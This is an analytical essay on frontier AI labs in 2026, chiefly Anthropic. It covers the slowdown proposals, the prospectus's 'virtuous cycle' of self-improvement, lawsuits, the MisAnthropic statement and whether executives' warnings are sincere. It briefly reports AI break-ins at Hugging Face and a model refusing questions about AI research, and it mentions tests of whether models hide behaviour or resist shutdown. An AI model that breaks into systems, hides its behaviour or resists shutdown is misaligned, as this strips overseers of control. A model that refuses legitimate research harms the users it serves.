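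*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger agreed with him publicly and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On the same Tuesday, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

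David Sacks complained that the resignation looked organised, because the Wall Street Journal had published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Coxon may well have planned the publicity, since people who resign to change an industry usually want attention. But the timing has no bearing on whether the race is dangerous.

Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, a hostile commentary, quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He feared that within six to twelve months a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could take over the entire internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the labs, and democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He also wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian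 governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that those governments complied.

Altman and Musk endorsed the essay, and President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* called the plan a cartel that would use compliance costs to shut out smaller competitors. A slowdown arranged among the leading companies would restrict competition, which is a good reason for governments rather than companies to set its terms. But a limit that applied only at the frontier would help smaller companies by giving them time to catch up.

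Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, ten days after the essay, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Amodei had asked for a slower pace, not an end to releases, so the launch did not contradict him. Anthropic had presumably done most of the training before he published. But the launch showed that the company would not wait for its own proposal to succeed before releasing better models. OpenAI, which had promised less, shelved its next release that month over safety problems.

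### The prospectus

An American company that sells shares to the public has to describe both its strengths and its risks in a prospectus. A lab's prospectus is therefore a good place to compare what the lab warns about with what it is selling.

Mint reported that Anthropic's filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, potentially giving the company a competitive advantage. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. The Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic's claim that its accelerated development was "strengthening our leadership position" alongside the company's warning that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems".

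Both could be true, since the same process can make a company richer and the world less safe. The cycle that Anthropic described is also not full recursive self-improvement, because people still direct the work. But in the three-step defence, speed is a regrettable requirement for staying at the frontier. Investors read that speed was one of the reasons to buy the shares, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic would gladly give it up.

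### Four advocacy groups sue

On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXSI. The groups rely on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI, whereas the states' suits against OpenAI mostly concern reassuring statements about its products.

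CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that Amodei in 2025 put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25%. Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who represents the advocacy groups, told Common Dreams that the companies "must match their rhetoric with action".

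The groups argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair business practices by creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* notes that the groups cite past and possible future incidents. They want a court to stop the five companies from developing or releasing new models. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, the order would also forbid work on AI that continuously improves without human oversight. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond.

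The quotations are good evidence that the executives knew of a risk, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Altman's remark was eleven years old and predated every model the groups want to stop. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere may be more useful in court, because they interfered with real computers.

Even a complete victory would bind only five companies, so the labs could repeat the first step of their defence, that others would carry on. The suit may also discourage candour. If a court treats an honest estimate of danger as an admission, lawyers will tell executives to stop giving estimates.

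### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In a preamble, the organisers wrote that Anthropic and its rivals were racing to build superintelligence, but that only Anthropic presented itself as a safety company and used that reputation for commercial and political ends.

The statement's signatories first accuse Anthropic of trying to win the race to self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control and leave a few people with too much power. They then accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of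 the greater good".

The National counted at least 80 signatories at launch, and by 24 November the Center for AI Safety reported more than 1,000. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists in mathematics and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Many had objected to the labs before, among them Gary Marcus, Tristan Harris, Connor Leahy and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Phil Aroneanu also signed; he runs one of the groups behind the November lawsuit.

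The signatories included both people who want AI to slow down and people who want it to go faster. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and three leaders of the PauseAI movement signed, as did the programmer George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger in a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

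Accelerationists' criticism had been growing since the summer. In July, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* described founders who resented Anthropic for launching products that competed with its customers. Researchers disliked a model that refused questions about AI research. Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, said public fear gave Anthropic "leverage to get regulations done in their favor". When critics objected to his warnings about open-weight models, Amodei said the company had "never advocated for a ban" on them.

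The wording helped hold this alliance together because people who wanted opposite legislation could both endorse it. Someone who wants a pause can read "self-serving regulation" as regulation too weak to restrain Anthropic, while someone who wants open models can read it as regulation strict enough to hurt Anthropic's competitors.

### Testing the claims

The best-supported claim is that Anthropic warns about self-improvement and pursues it anyway, since its own documents contain both the warnings and the "virtuous cycle". Tegmark overstated when he told The National that the company boasted to prospective investors "in private", because anyone can read the prospectus. The claim that Anthropic is trying to achieve self-improvement first is an inference, though Coxon's account and the remark about second place both support it.

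Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges, most clearly when it dropped its general commitment to pause, but the charge that it did so quietly is only partly fair. It published the February revision with a long explanation, and the press covered it widely. The charge better fits October 2024, when Anthropic put a wider exception in a footnote, and May 2025, when it narrowed a security standard days before having to meet it.

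Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The Center for AI Safety accuses the company of resisting SB 1047 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AEGIS Act. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic eventually came to favor SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53. The draft bill of October 2026, which would have stopped states from suspending dangerous models, is better evidence for the accusation.

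Anthropic has presented itself as the safer company since its founding, and safety may well have helped it recruit, but that does not make the branding false. Whether it misleads depends on whether people take "safe" to mean safer than other labs or safe enough for what Anthropic is building. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, which supports the claim that it is safer than other labs. But the same index gave it a C+, which is weak evidence that it is safe enough, and Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence is worse than anything in the statement.

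The last claim, about amassing power, is the hardest to test because it concerns motive as well as conduct. Anthropic is gaining power by any ordinary measure. Its share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. An unusual check on its management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can still elect most of the board now that the company is public. This check will have little effect unless the trust is willing to overrule managers when a great deal of money is at stake.

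### Objections and replies

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has also criticised Anthropic, thought the statement was too strong. According to Exame, Hendrycks said that some organisations privately agreed with the statement but would not sign it for fear of losing relationships or funding. If so, the list of signatories understates support for the statement, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

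The Center for AI Safety blames this silence on Anthropic's money, calling the company's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety work. That looks exaggerated, since *Follow the Power* lists large grants to safety groups from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. But Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round, so the concern about financial ties remains even if "sole" is wrong. That concern will become more serious if Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares.

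Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks was advising xAI in 2025 when it released Grok 4 without a system card, and xAI later failed the index that Anthropic topped. These ties make it fair to ask why the statement singles out Anthropic. The organisers answer that no other lab promotes itself so heavily as safe. That is a reasonable basis for a complaint about branding, but a weaker one for a warning about danger, because an investor who avoided Anthropic and bought shares in a less careful lab would not have made anyone safer.

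Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* objects that groups such as the Center for AI Safety want to control AI themselves, through monitored chips and international agencies. The objection identifies a real disagreement about who should hold the power that Anthropic is accused of seeking, though it doesn't apply to signatories like Hotz and Verdon, who favour acceleration. Even so, a law differs from a decision inside a company because voters can repeal the law.

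Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The nearest thing to a reply is Amodei's answer to Calvin a month earlier, in which he listed sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, supporting export controls, and recently contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These are evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but a lab could make all of them and still be speeding up the race.

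### Calling for a slowdown without stopping alone

In June, Anthropic had written that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. PauseAI's headline, *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, presented this as a call for a pause, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called it "a cry for help". By November he had signed the statement against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported Anthropic's proposal alongside its release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

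A lab can sincerely campaign for everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a slowdown by every lab would cut the risk to 5%. A careful lab that doesn't speed up the race would then prefer a general slowdown (5%) to racing alongside the others (10%), but would rather race than leave the race to them (12%). More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs took a similar view in July, when they asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

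The argument for staying in the race fails with the other invented figure. If the lab's presence speeds up the race, staying in carries a 13% risk, and the lab should campaign for the slowdown from outside. Its call for collective action would be the same in both cases, so critics have to look at what the lab does while it waits for the slowdown.

Waiting for others becomes an excuse when a lab uses it to avoid steps it could take alone. A lab with a clear lead can slow down without letting a careless rival set the pace, which is why Anthropic's current policy still requires a delay in that situation. A lab can also let in outside inspectors, as Anthropic has done, and spend less on automating its own research, which Anthropic apparently has not done. It can describe the agreement it wants precisely enough for others to accept or refuse, and support laws that would hold it to the same terms.

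On that last point, Anthropic had made little progress by October. In a defense of the company's draft bill quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino said some ideas, including those in Amodei's essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language". That was a fair answer a month after the essay, but Anthropic had been describing the conditions for a pause since June, and had warned in the same document that the world did not have decades to arrange one.

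## Whether the warnings are sincere

Several charges against the labs depend on what their leaders believe. An executive who invents a danger to sell a product is deceiving people, whereas one who believes in the danger is at worst mistaken. The leaders' alarm does not reveal whether they are sincere. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* points out that some people take the alarm as proof that the danger is serious, and others as a sign that the labs want to slow their enormous spending.

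### Lying, self-serving belief and belief that pays

People at an AI lab who warn that its models are dangerous may know that the models are safe, in which case they are lying. They may sincerely believe the warning because, after years in a business that profits from such warnings, they see danger in every new model. Or they may have found a real danger, and the lab will profit from their telling the truth.

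The best evidence that the warnings are insincere would be lab staff expressing less fear in private than in public. Jacob Coxon described the opposite. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Mowshowitz adds, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that labs discourage their current staff from discussing extinction, which would be odd if such talk were marketing. That point is weaker, since companies usually want to control who delivers their marketing.

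Self-serving belief is harder to detect because the believer is not hiding anything. One sign is accepting a belief's convenient consequences while resisting the others. A lab leader might be right to fear AI and still persuade himself too easily that his own company has to build it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, but he thinks labs exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could simply stop. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reported his views along with those of 11 other current and former lab employees.

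Someone who sincerely holds a profitable belief should have held it before it was profitable, and should keep it when it starts to cost them money. Some of the labs' harshest critics accept that the fear is sincere. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls most people who warn about AI "genuinely sincere", but describes Anthropic's version of the warning as "commercially useful". By contrast, the investor Michael Burry dismissed the recent warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery", according to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety* (2026).

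### Scott Alexander's argument

On 15 October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that safety warnings are not a corporate plot. He called the charges of marketing, distraction and regulatory capture all "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

1. Experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside.
2. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
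3. As a corporate plot, the warnings would be extremely stupid.

The first reason mainly shows that the danger could be real whatever the labs' motives are. The second is about motive, at least for the leaders whose earlier views are on record. The third holds only if companies are good at choosing plots.

### What 1,580 researchers said

Alexander's first premise relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The group asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher could therefore give a high probability while expecting people to survive but permanently lose control of their future.

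Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, so Alexander's statement that over half did so is narrowly correct.

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. About 760 of them thought the risk was at least 10%. If everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was lower, the true share would be about 4% of those invited. That is surely too low, but the true share could be above or below 51%, depending on whether worried researchers were less or more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings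 have made people underestimate the survey's methods.

The choice of respondents can strongly affect survey results on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people who attended a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The mean answer to a similar question was 16.2% in the previous AI Impacts survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Small differences between the two questions may explain part of the gap.

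Wording can also change the answers a great deal. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date by which they gave even odds that every occupation could be automated was 2098, even though the two events sound nearly the same. The 10% figure is therefore best read as a sign that many researchers take the danger seriously, not as a measurement of it.

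AI Impacts thinks its survey probably reached too few researchers at frontier labs, because those labs now publish less at the venues it used to find respondents. The survey therefore does not show that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders. If Dario Amodei was answering the same question, his 25% estimate of a disastrous outcome would put him among the most worried quarter of respondents.

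Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions. But Hinton left to warn people, so his case still supports the argument. Outside experts also disagree with one another. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that a virus made to an AI's design would more likely fail than work, because one misplaced component can ruin it (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

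### How independent are the independent experts?

Many of the best-known outsiders used to work at AI labs. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A reader of Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI, to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Money may soon bring lab employees and outside advocates closer. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees made rich by share sales to spend heavily on AI safety advocacy.

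Such ties probably affect some opinions more than others. A researcher whose friends work at Anthropic, or whose grant comes from its staff, has a reason to criticise the company less. *What just happened?* complains that the safety community hardly criticised the labs until recently. It is less clear why friendship with a lab's staff would lead anyone to invent a risk of extinction, though an organisation that exists to prevent extinction has an interest in people fearing it.

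Most of the survey's respondents are academics without company affiliations, according to Alexander, so the objection applies less to them. The labs may still have influenced them. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, after the heads of three labs had signed the extinction statement. AI also improved quickly in that period, so the researchers may have been responding to what they saw in their own work. But if some of them raised their estimates because Altman and Amodei sounded worried, their answers are partly based on the labs' own claims.

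### What Amodei said before Anthropic

Alexander's oldest evidence is a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei took part, along with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has since become one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence. Amodei had no AI product to advertise at the time, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and, according to Alexander, he did not yet work in technology.

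Someone who takes part in a debate about a danger knows the arguments but may not fully accept them. Amodei's own account, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), starts later. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks "as early as 2016", five years before he helped found Anthropic.

By July 2017 he was at OpenAI, and he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the lab's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. He was already afraid that companies would neglect safety in an arms race. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

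If Hedley remembers this correctly, it is good evidence of Amodei's sincerity but not of OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, Amodei has said he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to be sincere. He now competes with them, so his opinion should also be discounted somewhat. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman did speak of AI ending the world, but a single remark is much weaker evidence than years of work on the problem.

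The early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear for Anthropic's benefit, but it doesn't rule out that commercial considerations affect what he says now. Even if his fear dates from 2013, investors, lawyers and a press office may influence which danger he stresses in 2026, when he speaks and what remedy he proposes. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in February that Amodei had admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

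### Would the plot be stupid?

Some evidence supports Alexander's third premise. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel an American backlash against AI, particularly against data centres, which the labs badly need. Baker also thought Amodei had "lost the argument" about regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Amodei's new proposals for legislation, published on 30 November, met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Lawyers suing the labs have also used their leaders' warnings against them.

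On the other hand, Anthropic had just sold a record amount of shares. The sale does not show that the warnings worked as a strategy, since nobody knows whether the company would have raised more or less without them, but it makes the strategy hard to call stupid. Companies also often adopt bad strategies, so the warnings may have been a deliberate strategy even if they backfired.

A company can also profit from a belief it holds sincerely. Fortune titled one section of a profile of Anthropic "Safety leads to sales". A bank that wants a chatbot to handle customers' accounts has good reason to prefer a cautious supplier. Anthropic could win that contract because its staff sincerely worry about AI, and the income could make the worry easier to maintain. Alexander's argument works well against the claim that executives made up the danger, but it barely addresses this possibility.

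### Calvin, Amodei and the cost of safety

If a lab's early statements cannot show whether its warnings are sincere, the sacrifices it makes for safety may help. In October, Nathan Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei replied with his own list, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* on 21 October. Amodei argued that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's examples.

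A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if a company that cared about nothing but profit would have been less likely to make it. The right-hand column below gives a possible selfish reason for each item, though nobody has shown that any of these was the real reason.

| Cost Amodei claims | Possible selfish reason |
|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular | The law required little that Anthropic was not already doing |
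| Biology filters so strict that competitors use them as a selling point | Fear of lawsuits and disgrace if Claude helped to cause an epidemic |
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June | A shortage of computing power, or the publicity |
| Asking in June for a government power to block models | A federal power might replace stricter state ones |
| Refusing the Pentagon's demands in February | Keeping staff and customers who would have objected to giving way |
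| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Making Claude harder for competitors to copy |
| Detailed reports on the risks of its models | A reputation for honesty with corporate buyers |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill before a share sale |

Anthropic's support for export controls is fairly weak evidence of sincerity, because the controls would help the company even if its leaders had no interest in safety. Amodei answers that supporting them has caused trouble with business partners the company depends on. The dispute with the Pentagon is much stronger evidence. It led to a court fight, as Dubach (2026) describes in *Two Anthropics*, and Anthropic could not have known how much business it would lose. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks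 other considerations forced several of them, in ways the public could not always see.

Calvin's examples need the opposite check, because a company that sincerely feared AI might have done the same things.

| Conduct Calvin cites | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips | Cheaper computing and less dependence on suppliers |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Demand from customers |
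| Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work | Some of that work may improve safety |
| Heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Influence over other labs, which Amodei thinks is greatest at the frontier |
| Dropping the general promise to pause | Flexibility, according to Amodei |
| A second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use | Flexibility again |
| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's break-ins on "misconfiguration" | An early and incomplete understanding of what had happened |
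| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | A blunt summary of a strategy it had followed for years |
| The draft bill | A compromise intended to win votes |

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better, and took responsibility for them. He said the first four predated his September call for a slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) supports this for the chips, since it appeared on 5 August. But a company can cut back a programme it has already started, so what Anthropic did with its research spending after September matters more.

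Amodei has since offered a better example. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better and improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. The summer's pauses, by contrast, followed break-ins. More than 100 employees will join the dozens who have already moved to safety and security work. But outsiders cannot check whether the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November.

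Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it to help improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company in a race might well wait longer only if its rivals had to, whether it was sincere or mainly wanted credit for waiting.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes did the right thing at a cost and sometimes did not. Pure lying explains that mixed record poorly, but the record fits both a sincere company that compromises and a self-serving one that accepts the sacrifices it can afford.

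### How far a warning should move a listener

Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Under Bayes' rule, the right amount of suspicion depends on how often a lab gives false alarms. If a lab would warn 90% of the time when a danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, its warning multiplies the odds of danger by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. A listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should then raise it to about 14%.

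Silence from the same lab would be more informative than a warning, because the lab is inclined to warn. It stays quiet 10% of the time when there is a danger and 40% of the time when there isn't, so silence divides the odds of danger by four and lowers the listener's estimate to under 3%.

This calculation depends on how often the lab gives false alarms, whether or not it is sincere. If the lab gives false alarms 60% of the time, the listener should move to 14% whether the cause is lying, interests that distort the lab's judgement, or honest staff who are too anxious. Proving that Amodei believes every word would therefore rule out lying as a cause of false alarms, but it would not show that he is right.

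An independent test can be much stronger evidence than a lab's warning. Suppose a tester reports a dangerous ability 90% of the time when a model has it and only 10% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by nine, which would raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability from 14% to 60%. It would take between five and six of the lab's warnings to have the same effect, and only if the warnings were independent. Warnings from five labs with the same commercial interest in sounding the alarm are less independent, so their combined weight is closer to that of one warning than of five.

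People can also measure the tester's error rate by running the test on models known to lack the ability, but they have no way to check whether Amodei would still have called for a slowdown in September 2026 if AI were harmless.

Existing tests mostly measure abilities such as hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute has published findings on whether Mythos and Astra can break into computer systems, so there is little need to ask about the makers' motives on that question. No comparable test exists for extinction, and Heidy Khlaaf objects that predictions of it are not falsifiable, as scientific claims have to be. Parts of the prediction can be tested, such as whether a model hides its behaviour or resists being shut down, but listeners have to judge the arguments for the rest themselves.
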